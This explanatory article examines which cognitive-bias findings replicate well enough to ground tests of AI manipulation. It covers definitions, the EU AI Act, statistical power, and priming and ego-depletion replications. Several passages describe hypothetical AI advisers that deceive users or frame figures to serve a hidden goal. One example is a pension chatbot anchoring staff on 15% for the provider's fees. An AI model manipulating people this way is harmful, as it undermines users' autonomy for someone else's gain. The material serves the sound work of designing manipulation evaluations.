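# Which cognitive-bias findings are robust enough to ground tests of AI manipulation

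## What a test of AI manipulation takes from psychology

A test of AI manipulation checks whether an AI system, usually a chatbot that gives advice, influences people by bypassing their reasoning rather than informing it. AI developers and government institutes run such tests, and European law now prohibits some of the conduct they test for. Many of the tests borrow from the psychology of cognitive bias. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard that arises from how a question or option is presented. For instance, people who see a high number just before estimating a price tend to give a higher estimate, even when the number is irrelevant.

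Psychologists have catalogued effects of this kind since the 1970s. Since the early 2010s, they have repeated many of the original experiments with far larger samples. Some of the effects held up, and others shrank or vanished. If an AI test relies on an effect that doesn't exist, or is a tenth of its published size, it will give wrong answers about the AI, often by missing a problem.

### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and coercion

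Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes its definition of manipulation from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They start from influence in general and split it into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of somebody's circumstances. Persuasion covers influence that a person could at least in theory resist. Manipulation sits inside it, next to rational persuasion, which relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. On this definition an AI's output is manipulative if it

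- is likely to change or reinforce what the user believes, prefers or does,
- gets there by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", and
- is likely to damage the user's autonomy in deciding, or the quality or integrity of the decision process.

Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and El-Sayed and colleagues treat a bias as the predictable error that a shortcut leads to. Because the middle condition contains an "or", a chatbot can meet it without exploiting a bias. Deception, which means instilling false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation, and a chatbot that lies about a fund's past returns meets the condition this way. A chatbot that states only truths can also meet it by arranging them to exploit a bias. Research on biases is relevant to this second case but hardly at all to the first.

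El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes several rival accounts. One defines manipulation as hidden influence. That fits cognitive biases well, since people rarely notice them, but it leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which the target almost always notices. Other accounts define manipulation as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure that stops short of coercion.

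The disagreement is sharpest over nudges, which are changes in how options appear that leave the options and their prices the same. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. People disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient if she picks the survival figure to persuade him to have the operation. Defenders of nudges reply that she has to describe the odds somehow. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man in a packed subway car who can't avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. It seems to matter that someone chose the wording, or the bump, to get a result. To show that an adviser is manipulative, a tester therefore needs evidence that the adviser's wording depends on the adviser's goal, as well as evidence that it triggers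 a bias.

### The wording of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses different criteria. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they meet further conditions. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these conditions. The techniques must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead people to take a decision they would not have taken otherwise. That decision must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

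The Act does not define a manipulative technique. According to the European Commission, such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities and circumstances that leave people open to influence. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion. It can cover a system that learned manipulative behaviour from its training data, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. An explanatory passage of the Act (*Recital 29*, on the European Commission's site) also includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so the law does not depend on the philosophers' account of manipulation as hidden influence.

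The law is much narrower than DeepMind's definition when it comes to harm, though. The Commission's guidelines mention security drills that send staff fake phishing messages. These drills may exploit cognitive biases without the staff knowing it, but they fall outside the ban because they cause no significant harm.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the distortion only has to be likely, and authorities should judge that likelihood partly on "existing scientific knowledge and methods". An authority that accused a chatbot of exploiting a bias would probably have to show that the bias has an appreciable effect on people, and an exaggerated finding would be poor evidence of that. Subliminal techniques, which come first on the Act's list, are already an awkward case because their effectiveness is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost certainly "wildly exaggerated" in the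 popular imagination.

### Whether the AI tries, and whether people move

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how often an AI uses manipulative tactics (propensity) and how far it changes what people believe or do (efficacy). Everyday talk of "manipulative AI" conflates the two. The researchers measure propensity as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one manipulative cue, meaning a tactic that raters or another model can spot in the text, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. To measure efficacy, they have some human participants talk to the model and others read one-sided information cards, then compare the groups. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

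Neither number measures successful manipulation. A model can fill its replies with guilt trips without changing anyone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy because a change of mind may come from the manipulative cues, from legitimate content such as good arguments, or from both.

Most tests so far have examined the model's behaviour rather than its effect on people, because such tests cost less to run. Anna Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, says that automated tests are the most common kind and useful for spotting when a model begins to behave in a certain way. But whether a passage persuades people depends on who they are, what they already believed and the setting in which they read it. Influence may also build up over repeated conversations. Gausen therefore calls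 randomised trials with people the "gold standard" for measuring the effect on them, though she also lists logs of real conversations after release as a way to track what users do. Programs that simulate users are a weaker substitute, since their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble real users.

### Two uses of a bias

Testers can use a cognitive bias as a probe, by building its effect into a test to detect whether an adviser exploits it or whether it sways a user. They can also use a bias as an explanation, by claiming that it is the reason an adviser changed someone's belief or choice.

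Framing means describing the same outcome in different terms, as with the surgeon's figures. A tester can use it as a probe by giving a medical chatbot a hidden goal, which is to get the patient to accept an operation in half of the conversations and to decline it in the other half. If the chatbot quotes the survival rate when its goal is acceptance and the death rate when its goal is refusal, the tester has shown that it fits its words to its goal, because the two figures carry the same information.

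Framing may not explain how chatbots influence people. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments from 2025 by Hackenburg and others, in which the factual richness of the replies did more to persuade people than personalisation or the scale of the model. If a chatbot persuades people by supplying facts, framing does not explain its influence, even if it worked well for catching the chatbot in the clinic.

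The two uses also require different evidence. A probe needs an effect that appears reliably in the test setting. An explanation needs an effect large enough to account for the influence, and preferably a trial in which researchers remove the bias and the influence drops.

### How large an effect is, and how far to trust the figure

Psychologists usually express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot put an average of £540 into a risky fund, people who don't put in £500, and the standard deviation is £100. Then d is £40 divided by £100, or 0.4. The groups still overlap a great deal, and a randomly chosen chatbot user will have invested more than a randomly chosen non-user about 61% of the time.

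Published values of d tend to be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of significant or expected results to reach print more often than others. A difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time when there is no true effect. With 20 people per group, d has to reach about 0.64 to be significant. If journals print only significant results in the expected direction, every published study with groups that size will show a d of at least 0.64, even if the true effect is 0.1.

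A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, so inflation in the published results carries over into its average. One way to adjust for this is to check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies that found no effect went unpublished, and to extrapolate to what a very large study would find. Another is to estimate how much more likely significant results were to be published, and to give extra weight to nonsignificant ones to compensate. The corrected average depends on assumptions about unpublished studies, and different methods can give quite different answers from the same data.

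Averages can also hide heterogeneity, which is real variation in the size of an effect between studies, beyond sampling error. If the true effects of a technique were normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about one in six would exceed 0.3, and about three in ten would go in the opposite direction. Such a technique might still be useful to a tester or a manipulator who could tell in advance where its effect would be strong.

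Better evidence comes from studies whose results nobody can filter afterwards. In a preregistered study, the researchers record their hypothesis, sample size and analysis before they collect any data, so they can't switch to a more favorable analysis unnoticed. In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run the same preregistered protocol and report every result. Since the procedure is the same everywhere, differences between laboratories also give a fairly clean estimate of heterogeneity. The weakness is that the laboratories test only one version of the experiment, so defenders of a failed effect can always say, sometimes with good reason, that it was the wrong version.

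### Why an inflated effect clears a manipulative system

The size of an effect determines how many people a test needs. With n people in each of two groups, the estimate of d has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of √(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, in a two-sided test that allows for differences in either direction, the estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get there in 80% of attempts, which statisticians call 80% power, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. So d has to equal 2.80 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

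n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people per group. Because of the square, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. Nudges provide a real pair of figures, since one large meta-analysis put their average effect at 0.43 and a later re-analysis corrected it to 0.04. A team that believes 0.43 will recruit 15.7 / 0.185, or about 85 people per group. If the truth is 0.04, it needed 15.7 / 0.0016, or about 9,800.

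| True effect (d) | People needed per group | Chance of a significant result with 85 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 85 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 393 | 26% |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 10% |
| 0.04 | about 9,800 | 6% |

Suppose an AI adviser exploits a bias and shifts people's choices by 0.04 standard deviations. A test with 85 people per group would have a 6% chance of finding a significant effect, compared with 5% if the adviser had no effect at all. The other 94% of the time, the team would find no significant effect and might well report that the system is safe.

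An effect of 0.04 would shift a yes-or-no choice that otherwise splits people evenly by 2 percentage points, or 20,000 people in every million users, though it is doubtful that so small an effect would ever count as appreciable impairment under the AI Act. The same test would also miss a true effect of 0.2, just under half of what the team expected, about three times in four.

The arithmetic matters mainly for tests of efficacy, because counting tactics in a chatbot's replies takes no participants and a tester can generate thousands of conversations at little cost. An inflated finding causes the opposite problem in these counts, because testers may mark a model down for a tactic that hardly influences anyone.

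Reporting a confidence interval along with the verdict partly solves this problem for efficacy tests. With 85 people per group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects consistent with the data) extends about 0.30 on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero is compatible with a true effect of 0.3. With 9,800 people per group, the interval extends less than 0.03 on either side.

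## Three positions on whether the bias literature can be used

Testers have to decide how much of the published psychology to believe before they build a bias into a test or name one as the cause of a result. A sceptic would say the published effect sizes are too distorted to use. A more moderate position is to keep a shortlist of well-replicated effects, usually anchoring, framing and defaults, and drop the rest. Testers could also ignore named biases, randomise which option the adviser favours, and measure how far people follow the advice.

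Few researchers have argued any of these positions in full. The evidence for scepticism and for the shortlist comes mostly from psychologists, statisticians and economists writing about human behaviour in general, so applying it to AI tests is an inference. The case for randomising comes from people who test AI systems, though they don't tell testers to give up on biases.

### An AI pension adviser

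A pension provider might give new employees an AI adviser that opens with "Shall we start from 15% of your salary?", although most of the staff pay in about 6%. The employee can ask about tax relief or take-home pay, and then types in a percentage. The provider charges fees on savings, so it earns more when people contribute more.

The 15% may work as an anchor, a number that shifts later estimates towards it. But an employee could reasonably take it as a recommendation, or a hint about what other people contribute. It isn't a default, because employees contribute 15% only if they type it in. A higher contribution may well be good for the employee, so a rise in contributions would not by itself show that the adviser had manipulated anyone.

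### The sceptical position

1. Journals have mostly published significant results, so published effect sizes are generally too high.
2. The inflation differs from effect to effect, and nobody can reliably work it out for a particular effect from the published studies.
3. A test needs a trustworthy effect size, both to decide how many people to recruit and to interpret a finding of no significant difference.

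So testers cannot use published effect sizes to calibrate tests of AI advisers.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) provides broad evidence for premise 1. It describes attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some drop was inevitable, because the project picked only positive results. Testers can't simply scale down every published effect by the same proportion, because the rank correlation between the original and repeated effects was only 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A large published effect is therefore a fairly weak sign of a large real one, which supports premise 2. However, the project covered social science in general, and a shortlist of unusually well-studied biases might replicate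 better.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) estimated that the average effect of nudges on financial choices is zero after correction. They did not write about AI, and they accept that some nudges may work. They would presumably reject premise 2, since their conclusion depends on a statistical correction. A sceptic who thinks nobody can undo the filtering can't rely on their estimate, because the corrected zero would then be no more reliable as a forecast for the pension adviser than the inflated average was.

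There is also a mathematical reason to distrust a literature full of large effects. Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2021), in *The piranha problem*, compare such effects to piranhas in a tank, where a large number of fish soon becomes a much smaller one. Suppose that *p* influences act on the same outcome, that they vary independently of each other, and that each has a correlation of at least τ with the outcome. The square of a correlation is the share of the outcome's variation that goes with that influence, and the shares of independent influences can't add up to more than 1. So *p* × τ² ≤ 1, or

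τ ≤ 1/√*p*.

The uncorrected average effect of nudges is a d of 0.43. If half of the people receive the nudge and half don't, this corresponds to a correlation of d/√(d² + 4), or about 0.21. At most 22 independent influences of that size can then act on one outcome. If the outcome were pension contributions, 22 such influences would leave about 3% of the variation to be explained by income, age, debts and everything else.

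This limit applies only to influences on the same outcome in the same population, and someone choosing a pension contribution doesn't meet 22 nudges at once. Tosh and colleagues argue against a "button-pushing" picture of people, in which many small prompts each have a large, predictable effect. They allow that a few effects may be large, so a supporter of the shortlist can accept their whole argument.

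A consistent sceptic makes no numerical forecast for the pension adviser. She expects a team that bases its sample size on the published anchoring effect to find a smaller effect than it hoped for, perhaps none, and to be unable to tell whether the adviser is harmless or the test was too small. If contributions rise, she won't credit anchoring just because textbooks list it. She would advise running a pilot with real employees and using the results to plan the test. Premise 3 is therefore weaker than it sounds. A test needs an effect size, or at least a confidence interval at the end, but the effect size need not come from the literature.

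### The shortlist position

1. Anchoring, framing and defaults keep turning up in large studies, including some whose results nobody could filter.
2. An effect with good evidence of its own does not become doubtful because a different effect failed.
3. Testers can show the same number or wording to people without any AI, which gives them a baseline for the adviser.

So testers can use these effects as probes, and can judge an adviser's pull on people against a known baseline.

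The most confident recent defence of the psychology is Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, an extract from a 2025 book by the economists Richard Thaler and Alex Imas. They reviewed the findings behind behavioural economics, repeated most of the major ones themselves, and concluded that the foundations "are not crumbling". The effects they name include loss aversion (losses weigh more than equal gains) and the endowment effect (people ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it). These differ from anchoring, framing and defaults, the three effects that AI testers would most like to use, so the extract supports the general approach more than it supports those three.

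Their explanation of why these findings lasted is useful for choosing a shortlist. The original effects were large, with selling prices roughly twice buying prices, so they did not depend on small differences that barely reached statistical significance. Researchers who extended an experiment also usually reran the original version as the control condition, so their extensions were also replications. Some of the people repeating the work were hostile to it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to disprove preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, and instead confirmed them. Thaler is assessing findings he originally picked himself, in a field he helped to found, so their success rate shouldn't be treated as typical of research on biases, though a shortlist doesn't require it to be.

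Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1* on their blog Data Colada, argue that defaults clearly change behaviour, whatever the average effect of all nudges. They add that publication bias might sometimes make published effects look too small, since researchers may not bother to study a large effect that everyone already expects. They too were writing only about psychology.

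Someone who holds this position expects employees to choose higher contributions when the adviser opens with 15% than with 5%. She also expects some of that difference to appear when a plain web page shows the same numbers without an adviser. If the adviser shifts contributions much more than the page does, the number alone can't explain the adviser's influence. To use the effect as a probe, she would vary the adviser's goal, as with the medical chatbot, and check whether the adviser opens with a higher number when the provider profits from high contributions than when it profits from low ones.

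The weak point is the "known baseline". Thaler and Imas themselves say that the size of an effect can vary substantially between contexts, even when the basic pattern is reliable. The testers would therefore have to measure the baseline with their own web page, on employees like the ones the adviser will talk to. They could still use the literature to choose which effects to try, but it would be much less useful for predicting how big a shift to expect.

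### The randomisation position

1. What a tester most needs to know is whether the adviser changes what people choose.
2. If a coin flip decides which option the adviser favours, the people in the two groups differ only by chance, and any further difference in their choices comes from the adviser's lean.
3. An adviser can influence people in ways that nobody has put on a list, so a test built around known biases may miss most of its influence.

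So testers should randomise what the adviser favours and measure the change, without assuming that any particular bias is at work.

For a choice between options A and B, the measure is

influence = P(A when the adviser favours A) − P(A when the adviser favours B).

In the trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), data analysts went with the lean randomly assigned to their AI agent 86% of the time. If people follow the lean that often in both directions, 86% choose an option when the agent leans towards it and 14% when it leans away, so the influence is 72 percentage points. Comparing two opposite leans isolates the lean's effect better than comparing an adviser with no adviser. Even a neutral pension adviser might raise contributions by explaining tax relief, and a comparison with no adviser would count this as influence towards the provider's goal.

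Researchers in this camp work on AI directly. Gausen favours randomised trials with people, and Herdağdelen and colleagues ran one without building in a bias. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives premise 3 some support. In that study, an adviser with only a hidden goal changed people's choices about as often as one that also had a set of psychological tactics. But Sabour and colleagues, like Akbulut and colleagues, define manipulation partly in terms of exploiting biases. The full argument, including the instruction to assume no bias, is extrapolated from these researchers' methods.

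A supporter of randomisation would test the pension adviser by having it favour high contributions for a randomly chosen half of the employees and low contributions for the rest, using whatever arguments it likes. She expects the first group to contribute more, even in a version of the test that forbids the adviser to mention a number first. If the first group settles on an average of 9% of salary and the second on 6%, the adviser's influence accounts for a difference of 3% of salary, or £900 a year for someone who earns £30,000.

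That figure alone would not show manipulation. The agent in the analysts' trial made the best honest case it could for its assigned side, which is close to what most definitions call rational persuasion. Under the EU's AI Act, an authority would still need to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique. Randomising the adviser's lean also measures how far it could move people if it had a goal, but not whether it has such a goal once deployed.

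### Where the positions part

The sceptic and the defender of the shortlist disagree about whether failed replications of other findings should lower confidence in those on the list. In *A Meta-Scientific Perspective on "Thinking: Fast and Slow"*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack audited Daniel Kahneman's bestseller chapter by chapter. The chapter on priming (the claim that barely noticed words or images change later behaviour) got the worst replicability score, though he warned that scores may not be very reliable for chapters that cite only a few studies. Even within priming, according to his blog Replication Index, Dolores Albarracín and Wenhao Dai complained in 2021 that critics had generalised from a few failed replications to the whole literature.

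Suppose a sceptic gives a published effect only a 20% chance of being real. A large preregistered replication might detect a real effect 95% of the time, and find a significant effect in the expected direction by chance 2.5% of the time when there is none. After one successful replication, the probability that the effect is real is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.02), or about 90%. Failed replications of other effects are therefore little reason to doubt that an effect that has passed such a test exists. The test does not establish how large the effect would be in a pension chat.

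They also read a near-zero average differently. Sceptics take the corrected figure for nudges as a reason to expect little from any of them. Simmons and colleagues think that an average over such different interventions is meaningless, corrected or not. In Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, Schimmack argues that the correction method can pull real effects towards zero. If either objection is right, the zero for financial nudges is almost no evidence about the pension adviser.

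It is also unclear whether the effects carry over to conversation. In many of the classic experiments, people saw a number or a sentence once and then answered. In a conversation, an employee can ask the adviser where the 15% came from, which might weaken the anchor, but the adviser can also repeat the figure five times with a new reason each time. It is hard to predict which would matter more, and repeating the original experiment with more people wouldn't settle it.

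People may also change their decisions because they trust advice, not because of a bias. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their analysts "were persuaded or went along", and Sabour and colleagues suggest that people may put too much trust in an AI's apparent objectivity on financial questions. In the pension case, testers could let some employees see the 15% being drawn at random. Contributions should still rise if anchoring is responsible, but should mostly stay the same if employees were following a recommendation.

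Finally, the camps disagree about whether the number of tactics an adviser uses predicts how much it influences people. A probe is still useful for detecting attempts at manipulation without such a link, but it needs one to forecast harm, and Akbulut and colleagues found no consistent link. The eight tactics they looked for don't include opening with a high number, so the pension adviser could get a perfect score on a count of those tactics even if every employee ended up paying in 15%.

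## Priming and ego depletion: what failed and why

The sceptic's best examples are social priming and ego depletion, two ideas that psychologists taught as established before large replications failed to support them. Social priming resembles the common fear that a chatbot could steer people with words whose influence they don't notice, and ego depletion resembles another, that it could keep pressing them until their self-control gives out.

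### Social priming

Social priming is the supposed effect of barely noticed cues on behaviour. In the best-known experiment on it, published by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows in 1996, participants unscrambled sets of words. Some got neutral words and others got words that fit stereotypes of old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". When the participants thought the study was over, the experimenters secretly timed their walk to the elevator. Those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a crowdsourced catalogue that its contributors have not fully checked, lists two such experiments with 30 people each. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and others repeated the experiment with 120 people and did not find the effect.

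Two years after the walking study, Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that thinking about professors made people better at trivia. People who had imagined life as a professor scored 13 percentage points higher than people who had imagined life as a soccer hooligan. The experiment had 43 participants, according to FORRT. When Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg later reran the experiment with a colleague, the gap was 2 or 3 points and appeared only among men.

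*Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) describes a much larger test, using a protocol that Dijksterhuis helped to develop. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a professor or a hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions, supposedly for a different researcher. Forty laboratories took part, but only 23 recruited enough men and women for the preregistered analysis. Among the 4,493 people in those 23 laboratories, the professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher than the hooligan group (95% confidence interval −0.71 to 1.00). Among the 6,454 people in all 40 laboratories, it scored 0.02 points lower. The effect was no larger in men than in women.

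One reply is that the priming method had become too well known to work. Nearly two thirds of the students said there could be a link between the writing and the trivia. O'Donnell and colleagues therefore looked at the third of the sample who either saw no link or thought the writing hadn't affected their score. They found a gap of 2.3 points, close to what the original researchers got in their reruns. But they hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and when they repeated it with all 40 laboratories, the gap fell to 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. A new experiment with people who have never heard of priming might be worthwhile. Even if the 2.3-point gap is real, it is less than a fifth of the original effect.

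Defenders also cite meta-analyses, several of which still support priming. Daniël Lakens examined the significant results on professor priming with a p-curve, which checks whether such results cluster well below the 5% threshold, as they should if the effect is real. He concluded that the published studies contained evidence for the effect. The 23 laboratories then found almost no effect, so a favourable p-curve did not guarantee that the finding would replicate.

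In the original money-priming experiments, reminders of money increased support for free markets and social inequality, with effect sizes of around 0.4 to 0.8. FORRT cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 246 experiments, in which the 47 preregistered ones had average effects between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the outcome, and every confidence interval included zero. When preregistered studies of a claim find almost nothing, a positive average across the other studies is weak evidence for it. The money-priming results don't prove that all social priming is false, and FORRT still rates the evidence as mixed for achievement priming, the claim that words like "win" and "strive" improve performance on a task.

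### Priming in word recognition

Psychologists also use "priming" for a much more modest effect, semantic priming, which has replicated well. For example, people recognise the word "cat" slightly faster after "dog" than after "bus".

*Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues) tested semantic priming in 19 languages with 25,163 people. Participants saw about 800 strings of letters or characters and decided whether each was a real word. On average, they were about 31 milliseconds faster when the previous word was related in meaning. The effect appeared in every language, and its size varied only a little.

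This effect is small, about 0.12 of the standard deviation of a person's own response times, and a researcher who timed each person once would probably miss it. It's reliable because the researchers took many measurements from each person, within moments of the cue, and averaged them over thousands of people. It is much less reliable as a measure of individuals. When Buchanan and colleagues split each person's trials in half, the priming scores from the two halves had an estimated reliability of only 0.08, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. So researchers could not use this task, at least, to identify which users are easy to prime.

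Semantic priming shows only that one word makes a related word easier to recognise. People sometimes cite it as support for social priming, since both supposedly work by activating related ideas in memory, but it doesn't show that priming can also make people walk slowly or spend more money.

### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that people who use it on one task have less for the next. Roy Baumeister and his students introduced it in 1998. A 2010 meta-analysis put the average effect size at 0.62, which is large by the standards of social psychology.

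The first big test was *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), by Martin Hagger and others. It covered 23 laboratories and 2,141 people and found an effect size of d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs had approved the task but later said they had felt rushed into doing so. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister adds that the replicators used a stripped-down version of the task that mostly failed to deplete anyone.

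Vohs then helped lead a test with tasks that depletion researchers had proposed. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, recruited 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. In 20 of the laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page, and then either carried on or switched to more complicated rules about neighbouring vowels. The researchers then measured how long they persisted with puzzles, most of which were unsolvable. In the other 16, participants wrote a story, half of them avoiding any word that contained "a" or "n", and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

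The overall effect was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of around 0.3. The preregistered rules excluded 30% of the participants, far more than the researchers expected. In an exploratory analysis that included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

### Were the tasks too weak?

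Baumeister's main defence is that researchers who find no depletion effect usually did not deplete their participants in the first place. He compares a short task to waking ten minutes early, which affects people less than losing four hours of sleep.

The 2021 data allow a rough test of whether effort depletes self-control. Participants rated how hard the first task was, and the difference between the depleted and control groups was far larger for the writing task (d = 3.09) than for the letter task (d = 0.46). If effort depletes people, the writing task should have had the larger effect on self-control, but its effect was 0.01, against 0.12 for the letter task. The comparison isn't clean, because the laboratories also measured self-control differently in the two versions, and estimation questions, such as one about watermelons, may be a poor measure of it.

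The tasks used in 2021 may also have required effort without causing much depletion. The depletion groups reported much more effort and frustration than the controls but only slightly more fatigue (d = 0.24), and Baumeister regards depletion as a kind of fatigue. Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue. However, participants rated their fatigue after the self-control test, so some who gave up early may have decided they were tired to explain why they had stopped.

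*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a flash that naturally draws the eye. They then did a go/no-go task, which requires pressing a key for most signals and holding back for others. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied from sample to sample.

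| Multi-lab test | Laboratories or samples | People tested | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and others, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| An earlier test by Junhua Dang and others, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

This is a success for the defenders, who had predicted that a stronger manipulation would work. Sorting the tasks by length instead of effort gives something like a dose-response pattern: an effect of 0.01 after five minutes of restricted writing, 0.12 after eight minutes of the harder letter rules, and over 0.3 after half an hour or more. But the tasks and outcomes differed, so a cleaner test would randomly assign people to 5, 15 or 40 minutes of the same task.

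Michael Inzlicht, who took part in the 2021 test, thinks the new study shows the effects of fatigue, which nobody doubted, as the title of his *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* suggests. Physicians prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics at the end of a long day, and medical workers are less likely to sanitise their hands at the end of a 12-hour shift. Ego depletion was interesting because a few minutes of self-control were supposed to weaken the next act of self-control, and that claim still lacks good support. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) reports another failure to find the effect, in an experiment that did reproduce the Stroop effect (people are slow to name the colour of ink when the word spells a different colour).

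Publication bias would produce the kind of one-sided literature that Baumeister also cites as evidence for depletion. He argues that hundreds of published studies support the effect and almost none find the opposite, whereas luck would produce errors in both directions. But researchers are likely to shelve a reversed result or blame it on a botched experiment. His complaint that multi-lab tests rely too much on computers doesn't apply to the 2021 letter task, in which an experimenter handed out paper puzzles and participants rang a bell to stop.

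Short tasks therefore seem to have an effect between zero and 0.15. Longer tasks probably impair self-control for a while, though the estimate of 0.3 comes from a single project that used one pair of tasks.

### What the failures have in common

Most of the original studies were very small. With 30 people in two equal groups, as in the walking experiments, an observed effect must reach about d = 0.75 to be statistically significant.

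Many studies also left researchers free to choose their outcome. In the ego-depletion literature, one team expected depleted people to give more to charity, while another expected them to spend less time helping a stranger. Such choices can matter even within one task. In the 2021 test, Vohs and colleagues had preregistered an outcome that combined the time people spent on the puzzles with the number of attempts they made, and the combined effect was not significant. Time alone gave a significant effect of 0.15, with depleted participants giving up about 27 seconds sooner, and attempts alone gave 0.05. Without a preregistered plan, a laboratory could have published only the time result.

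Social priming also needs a long causal chain. The word "bingo" has to bring old people to mind, that has to bring slowness to mind, slowness has to affect how the person intends to move, and the intention has to survive until they reach the corridor. In the simplest case, where each step depends only on the one before, the correlation between the cue and the behaviour is the product of the correlations along the way. With four fairly strong links of 0.5 each, it is

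0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06,

which corresponds to a d of about 0.13. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 1,000 people per group. A single link of 0.5 would need only about a dozen. The links in semantic priming are few, and the response comes almost at once.

A stronger cause should usually have a stronger effect. The restricted writing task counted as evidence against ego depletion in 2021 because it took far more effort than the letter task but did no more harm to later performance.

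### Could anyone have predicted the failures?

The features the failed findings share are easy to list in hindsight, but expert judgment gave little warning in 2021. Vohs and colleagues predicted an ego-depletion effect and tested for it using the tasks that researchers at the participating laboratories had rated most effective and feasible. Their preregistered analysis did not find the effect.

The four features also don't sort past cases very well. Buchanan and colleagues complain that research on semantic priming suffered from small samples too, yet the effect is real. Before any replication, small samples are a good reason to expect an inflated estimate, but a tester can't infer from them whether the true effect is zero. The length of a causal chain depends on how people count the links, and a defender of ego depletion could count only one, from tired to careless. Anyone who rejected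 depletion in 2021 because more effort did not do more harm would have wrongly predicted that the longer task in 2025 would fail too.

The features are probably best treated as reasons to pilot an effect before building a test around it. To learn whether they predict which effects replicate, researchers would have to score a set of effects before replicating them and then compare the scores with the results. One prediction is that a number people only glimpse should move their estimates less reliably than one they have to consider, because more steps must occur between seeing it and making the estimate.

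An effect's record in large preregistered tests is far more informative than any of this. Social priming effects have mostly not passed such tests, and whether ego depletion has passed depends on how long the tiring task lasts.

### Claims that an AI steers people with hidden words

The EU AI Act restricts subliminal techniques, which in the strict sense rely on cues too brief or faint for people to perceive, such as a word flashed for a few hundredths of a second. An AI that generates video could in principle insert such a cue. An ordinary text chatbot can't, because users can read every word it writes for as long as they like. The closest it could come is social priming, for example by scattering words like "treat" and "luxury" through an answer about holidays to try to get the user to book an expensive one.

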